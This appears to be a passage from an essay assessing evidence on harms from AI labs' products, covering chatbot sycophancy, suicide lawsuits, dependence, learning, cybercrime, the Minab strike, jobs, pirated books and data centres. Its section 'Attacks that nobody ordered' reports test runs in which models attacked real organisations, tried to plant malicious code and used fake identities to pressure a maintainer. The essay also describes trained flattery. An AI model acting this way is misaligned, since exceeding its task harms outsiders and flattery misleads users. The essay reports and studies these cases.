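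Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that he had never meant such policies to make careful companies stop while others carried on. The proposal he helped develop in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had suggested an escape clause for that situation. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. But he thinks that if it paused alone, on evidence this unclear, most people would think it was raising a false alarm. Carlsmith had similarly argued that some competitors intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so setting an example would not stop them. GovAI also thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it would not follow. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

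This is a good defence of the decision, but it weakens the argument for backing Anthropic. If a careful lab will not make large sacrifices unless its rivals do too, the safeguards it can spread are mainly those that require small ones. Karnofsky more or less embraces this, since he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". Tallinn is more hopeful. On Manifold he called the delay of Mythos the first serious sign that a company could restrain itself, and thought it might relieve the pressure on everyone else. But the restraint was fairly short. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards.

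The benefits of backing a careful lab outweigh the near-term harm only if the lab causes rivals to adopt safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, and those safeguards prevent more harm than an extra competitor creates. The safeguards Anthropic credits itself with spreading are aimed at catastrophes. A filter for questions about pathogens doesn't protect a teenager who confides in a chatbot, so the argument depends almost entirely on how much catastrophic risk these safeguards remove. It would be stronger if labs also copied one another's protections for ordinary users. They might, because parents, schools and employers can choose the safer product. But a company that makes its chatbot less absorbing may lose customers to one that doesn't, in which case competition lowers standards.

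## Evidence on harm to users

The cases for and against giving support both depend on how much AI products harm their users. Some of the evidence consists of allegations, often made in lawsuits, that no court or study has yet tested. Some consists of correlations between using a product and being worse off, which could exist simply because unhappy people use the product more. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different conditions, because these can show what a product causes. Most of the research is about ChatGPT and Claude, with much less about Gemini.

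### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates as shares of the people who use the product in a given week. It gives no total, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. At that number, the shares come to:

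| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them twice.

These numbers are large, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users were probably ill or suicidal before they opened the app. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that 3.7 million American adults, or 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and some may be better off for having talked to ChatGPT. OpenAI's count of 560,000 covers people whose messages contained possible symptoms, whatever they wanted from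 the conversation, though Windows Central described them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system raises false alarms, and compares it to a test for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example, suppose 240,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them, or 192,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 400,000 people, it would flag roughly 590,000 in total. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but only about a third would be real cases. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, because the system misses some people and a weekly figure leaves out anyone whose crisis came in a different week.

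Emotional attachment is a little different, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But being fond of a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful. OpenAI says it looks for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and it counts possible signs of this rather than confirmed cases.

How ChatGPT answered these people matters more than how many there were. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations in each of three categories. On those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, against 27% for the version released that August. On suicide and self-harm the score rose from 77% to 91%, and on emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rates in ordinary use would have been much lower.

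OpenAI estimates that the update cut poor responses in ordinary use by 65% to 80%. It did not publish how common they were before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people were affected. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the August model, which hundreds of millions of people were using, was much worse than it needed to be.

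### Deaths and the courts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT acted as his suicide coach and isolated him from people who loved him. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement before safety. Their lawyer said the trial would examine whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. If he proves that it did, critics will have much better evidence that competition between labs hurts users.

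OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could be right about what the messages say, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still make things worse in other messages. It is harder to work out whether he would have lived if the product had been safer, and his earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle that.

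More suits followed. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) grouped twelve suits, including the Raines', into one proceeding and paused them until a judge was assigned to it, which the Raines had opposed. Seven of the suits came from a single group of plaintiffs. Relatives of people who had died brought four of these, and users who said that ChatGPT had harmed them brought the other three. Their lawyers blame the product's design, including its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to prolong conversations.

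The Raines' case does not appear to have reached trial or a settlement. In August 2026 the judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling lets the suit continue but is not a finding that OpenAI was at fault.

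Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state may be able to win on charges like these without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory would not necessarily give a funder much evidence about the deaths.

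One of the newest private suits could test causation more directly than the Raines' does. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the court accepts these claims, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that an earlier illness caused his death. But the claims come from his family's lawyers, and OpenAI has yet to answer them at trial.

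Two other suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, a couple allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the epilepsy medicine keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Causation may be easier to judge in such cases, because a doctor can compare the advice with what the patient should have done.

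Lawsuits cannot show how often such harm occurs. Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits could arise in either case, and no published study is large enough to determine which is true.

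### Flattery

In many of the suits, the plaintiffs blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with users and flattering them ahead of accuracy. It comes partly from training. Companies ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Because people often like being told that they are right, the chatbot learns to give answers that agree with them.

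The best-known example is a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and admitted that it had been "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). The company later explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it anyway.

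Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the update came out, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. If flattery played a part, it was the ordinary flattery of the earlier version, which OpenAI had not treated as serious enough to justify withdrawing that version.

There is causal evidence that flattery from chatbots affects users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. The experiments measured what people said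 they would do just after the conversation, not whether they later made peace.

A company that trains its chatbot to please users may make it worse for them, and the company will not see the problem in its user satisfaction figures.

### Emotional dependence

The largest experiment on dependence was a joint project by MIT and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all. At the end, participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or excessive use.

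The differences between the groups were small. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people who talked to the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who typed, and those who talked to the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower. Both voice groups were very slightly less lonely than the people who typed. Discussing personal topics lowered dependence by 0.06 points compared with open conversation, but raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale. Dependence scores at the start of the study had a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) of 0.73, so the largest effect on dependence was about 15% of a standard deviation.

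Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because the analysis adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. The type of chatbot affected that time, which ranged from 4.4 minutes a day for typing to 6.2 for the expressive voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment affects can distort the result. The benefits of voice also faded among heavier users, and those who spent longest with the neutral voice socialized less with other people than comparable users who typed.

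The finding that attracts most concern is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it, more prone to problematic use and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. The link was strongest for dependence. But this correlation doesn't establish that the chatbot caused harm, because participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, and those having a bad month might have turned to it more.

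It also provides little evidence about the kind of use described in the lawsuits. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. They were adults with an average age of 40, and the study lasted only four weeks. A company could learn much more by randomly giving some heavy users a version that encourages them to stop for the night and following both groups for a year.

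### Weakened judgement

Anthropic has looked for a subtler harm in conversations with Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using Claude itself to classify them so that people did not have to read private chats. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken a user's own judgement:

- Claude could distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
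- The user could hand over moral judgements, such as whether a relative is a bad person.
- The user could hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to say to a partner, word for word.

Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 showed potential for severe distortion of beliefs. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports potential for severe delegation of personal actions in about one in 6,000. The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of software conversations, which made up about 40% of all use.

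Most conversations with this potential contain no sign that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100) and taken an action at odds with their own values in 0.018% (about one in 5,600). Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said afterwards that "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

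Severe potential for distorted beliefs is rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the study's own illustration, it would arise 76,000 times a day. The classification is fairly rough, though. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of people's ratings, but the scale has only four steps, so one rater's "moderate" could be another's "severe". The study also has no comparison group, and these users might otherwise have turned to friends, horoscopes or internet forums, which also confirm people's suspicions.

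Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through flattery. It would agree emphatically that a user was being followed, or was a prophet, and the claims often escalated as the conversation went on. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. This matches the experiments on flattery and suggests that the problem is not confined to OpenAI. Among conversations on which users sent feedback, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people sending feedback may simply have changed.

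### Learning and skills

Experiments on learning give clearer answers, because researchers can give people a task, take the chatbot away and test what they remember. Anthropic ran one such experiment. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a short task with a software library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

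Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. The programmers chose how to use it, however, so the better scores may partly reflect more curious or more careful people. The trial was also small and tested people within minutes of a single task, so it cannot show whether a programmer who uses AI every day for a year ends up less skilled.

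The best independent trial, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. While practising mathematics, one group used a standard chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, a second used a tutoring version that offered teacher-prepared hints and avoided giving away answers, and a third had only their books and notes. The standard chatbot raised pupils' marks during practice by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%.

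The pupils then sat an exam without any AI. Those who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one, and didn't realise that they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI. Much of the harm thus came from a product that supplied answers on request. A fairly simple design change removed most of it, so a lab could reduce this harm without building a less capable model.

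### Benefits to users

AI can also improve learning considerably. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) tested a GPT-4 tutor on 194 Harvard physics students. Each student studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time. However, the students were unusually able, and the trial covered only two lessons. The course's own teachers had also designed the tutor with great care, so the students' experience was very different from that of a pupil asking ChatGPT for homework answers.

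The most encouraging mental health trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, a much bigger improvement than in those on a waiting list. But clinicians supervised the trial and stepped in when a conversation looked dangerous, a safeguard that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot count on. None of the favoured labs made Therabot, so the trial shows what this kind of technology can do for patients but is only indirect evidence about the labs' own products.

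The MIT and OpenAI study offers a weaker sign of benefit. Over the four weeks, its participants on average became slightly less lonely, by about 0.02 points on a four-point scale, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The benefits in these trials come mainly from tools that specialists designed for one purpose, while most of the alleged harms come from general chatbots, so a funder cannot simply subtract the harms from the benefits. The contrast gives some support to critics such as Gebru, who want companies to build systems with a defined use. General chatbots surely help many people too, with problems ranging from tax forms to loneliness, and Anthropic says that most of the conversations it studied were straightforwardly helpful. But researchers have measured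 those everyday benefits much less carefully. Popularity is weak evidence of benefit, because users give higher ratings to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them.

### What the products have caused

Experiments now provide good causal evidence of two harms to users. Flattering chatbots make people more sure of themselves in a quarrel and less willing to end it, and chatbots that give answers can leave students and programmers knowing less than if they had worked alone. The experiments measured these effects over minutes or weeks, and how long they last is unknown. The second harm depends heavily on how the product works and how people use it.

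Experiments on dependence show that a chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation slightly change how attached people become. Heavy use is correlated with loneliness but hasn't been shown to cause it. Anthropic's study documents users who regretted following Claude's advice, but it doesn't establish how many would have made a similar mistake without that advice.

Nobody has established in court or by experiment that a favoured lab's product caused a suicide or a lasting psychosis. Some of the allegations are detailed and may well be true. The worst harms are the hardest to test, because no ethics committee would let researchers give suicidal teenagers a chatbot they suspected was dangerous. Better evidence will probably have to come from the labs' own records. The lawsuits may force OpenAI to disclose chat logs and internal test results. A lab could also introduce new safeguards to randomly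 chosen groups of users at different times and publish how often users in each group had a crisis. This would cost little and deny nobody a protection that already exists.

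## Evidence on harm to society

AI products also harm people who never chose them and can't avoid the harm by quitting. They include a passenger whose records a thief steals with a chatbot's help, a novelist whose books a lab copied, and a family living beside a data centre. A funder needs to know how bad such harm is and how much of it a favoured lab caused. Sometimes the lab did the damage itself, but more often it sold a tool that somebody else misused, or was one of many companies changing the economy at once.

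### Crime and propaganda

Much of the evidence on crime comes from the labs. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had begun using AI to carry out attacks as well as to get advice about them. In one case, criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extort money from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

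Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and other European countries. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and broke into airline systems holding records on tens of millions of passengers.

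Anthropic says that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. Its investigators could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so their judgement deserves some weight, but nobody knows how much the same people would have stolen without Claude. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases. Publishing them embarrasses the company but also advertises how capable its models are.

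A broader sample is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and everyone who used another company's model.

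OpenAI has reported more about propaganda. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of Russian accounts, banned in August 2026, that were using ChatGPT to promote a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In October OpenAI announced bans on two more operations, described in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian one ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian one invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

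These reports are good evidence that people tried to deceive the public with ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such operations usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

Attackers can often do without the favoured labs' models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so there is no account for a company to ban. Resellers sell illicit access to commercial models,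 which may include Claude and ChatGPT. Without a breakdown between the two, we cannot tell how much of the rise involved a favoured lab.

Open models are close behind the leading ones. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. If that pattern is typical, a favoured lab adds to crime mostly by giving criminals abilities some months earlier and by keeping its models better at the hardest tasks. The only misuse Anthropic found of its most capable models, which have extra safeguards, was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Some rival models may be catching up partly through distillation, which complicates the comparison.

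The size of the rise is also uncertain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks before the NCSC's warning, officials had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. This observation and the warning could both be right, because the AI-assisted attacks mostly used old weaknesses. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is somewhat reassuring for a well-run bank, but not for people who depend on organisations with no security staff, such as a small dental practice.

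### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the cases above, a person decided to do harm. But in July 2026, a Claude model attacked strangers without being told to, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the most capable models.

AISI gave seven models the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran it 122 times in total. In 10 runs a model went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

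In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

The test conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, which made the task appear to Mythos 5 to be unsolvable within the rules. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, since the model also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed.

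The model may have thought the people were part of the simulation. To investigate this, six AISI researchers replayed the scenario in a simulated environment (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

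Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told they were offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four in its first search of its records. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

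The damage so far is small, but the causal link to the labs is unusually direct because no criminal directed the model's actions toward the maintainer. The testers share the blame, though, because of how they set up the test. The incidents also make near-term harm harder to separate from catastrophic risk, since a model that deceives strangers to finish a task is a mild version of what safety funders fear most.

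### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the United States struck a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children died.

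American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson. The version in use that day reportedly still ran Claude. Coda Story reports that the Pentagon had cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic the day before, because the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

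Claude's role there is unknown. It may have summarised reports about the school or other targets, or played no part in choosing targets that day. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and Bloomberg also blames staffing cuts. "AI" in those reports could refer to Claude, to Maven's image recognition or to the whole system. If the file on the site was out of date, a model could have summarised it accurately and still passed on the error.

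In *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, The New Republic asked Claude about the strikes. Claude's answers are not evidence either way, because a chatbot has no access to what other copies of the model did in a military system.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" in a June interview with Bloomberg, but said he did not know what role Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human makes the final decision (Krishan, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026).

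The protection a human decision gives depends on how long the human has to make it. Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers work at once, so each had longer than that, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small". Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the bigger danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He said that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

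It is also hard to say what would have happened without AI. Armed forces made mistakes like this long before they had it. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But a system that lets commanders strike many more targets can cause more deaths even if its error rate is no worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, studied the introduction of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Maven was introduced there before Claude existed, so the finding concerns AI targeting in general and not Anthropic's part in it.

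### Jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Software development and customer service ranked high, while jobs such as nursing aide ranked low. In the November 2025 version, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed since generative AI came into wide use, compared with 13% in the August version. There was no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

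The three economists found much the same pattern after leaving out technology firms, which is evidence against the obvious rival explanation that these firms hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. They also compared workers within the same company, so a slump at one employer can't account for the gap. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. But this wasn't a randomized experiment, and something else that affected the same jobs at the same time may have contributed to the decline.

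Other researchers have found little or no effect on jobs or pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse on either measure than those who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than about 2%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among highly exposed workers, though they found hints that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

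These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a sixth of their jobs without much effect on a national average. Companies also find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff, and a graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in a study of people who already have one. Denmark has different labour laws, and the Danish data end in 2024, when AI was much less capable. Most likely, AI has made it somewhat harder for young Americans to enter a few occupations, and its wider effect was still small when these studies ended.

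None of the studies shows what any one lab contributed. If Anthropic had never existed, employers would have bought much the same service from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, perhaps a little later. Losing a job to AI also differs from losing savings to a thief because customers may gain from cheaper services, though that doesn't compensate the person who lost the job.

### Authors and pirated books

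Anthropic's own role is clearest with books. Its staff downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, most of them in June 2021 and July 2022, to build a permanent library it could use to train its models. Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued in 2024. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and the court gave preliminary approval that September. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees.

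People often take the settlement as proof that training AI on books is illegal, but Judge William Alsup had ruled the opposite that June:

- Training Claude on books was fair use, the American rule that lets people copy protected work for some purposes without permission.
- Buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use.
- Keeping a library of pirated copies was not excused by the plan to train on some of them.

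He left the damages for the pirated library to a trial, which the settlement avoided. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each book that someone wilfully copies, so Anthropic could have owed over $70 billion. The judge did not decide whether Claude's answers infringe copyright, because the authors had not claimed that they did. His ruling does not bind other courts. Two days later another judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but thought that training would often be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing books.

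The proven harm is therefore that Anthropic took books without paying for them. Claude may also reduce authors' sales, which could be a much larger harm, but nobody has measured this well. Alsup did not think copyright law protects authors from competition from AI, which he compared to the competition that comes from teaching schoolchildren to write.

Anthropic downloaded most of these books within 15 months of the funding round that Tallinn led in May 2021. Safety funders like him probably knew nothing about the downloads, but no other documented harm is so closely tied to the period when the company relied largely on their money.

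### Air and power near data centres

Colossus 1, a data centre in south-west Memphis, is the best-documented case of local pollution. Elon Musk's company xAI built it in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines. It installed many of these before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had several industrial polluters. TIME reported in August 2025 that researchers at the University of Tennessee had found a 79% rise in peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, around the site since it opened. Tests the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of pollution, but they covered only a couple of days and did not measure ozone.

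In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's computing capacity from SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. Because Anthropic now pays for the site's operation, it has some responsibility for the site's emissions since the deal, though it did not cause the pollution measured in 2025. Measurements from before and after the deal would show whether the air has improved or got worse.

Amazon built another very large site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that contractors had pumped out groundwater to dig the foundations, and that state officials were investigating whether this had dried up neighbours' wells. A well that failed during the pumping and recovered afterwards would be fairly good evidence that the pumping was the cause, and much easier to interpret than a change in a city's air.

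Electricity prices affect many more people but are harder to trace to one building. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025. If all of that reached customers, it would come to about $140 per person. The $9.3 billion covers every data centre in the region, including those that stream films and store photographs, and nobody has worked out a favoured lab's share.

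More demand for electricity doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller rises in retail prices, because more customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. This may not hold when demand grows faster than the supply of new power stations, as seems to have happened in the PJM grid region. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for grid upgrades and price rises caused by data centres built for it. Such a promise is easy to check if the company publishes its payments, and it would cost less than most safety measures.

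### Public benefits

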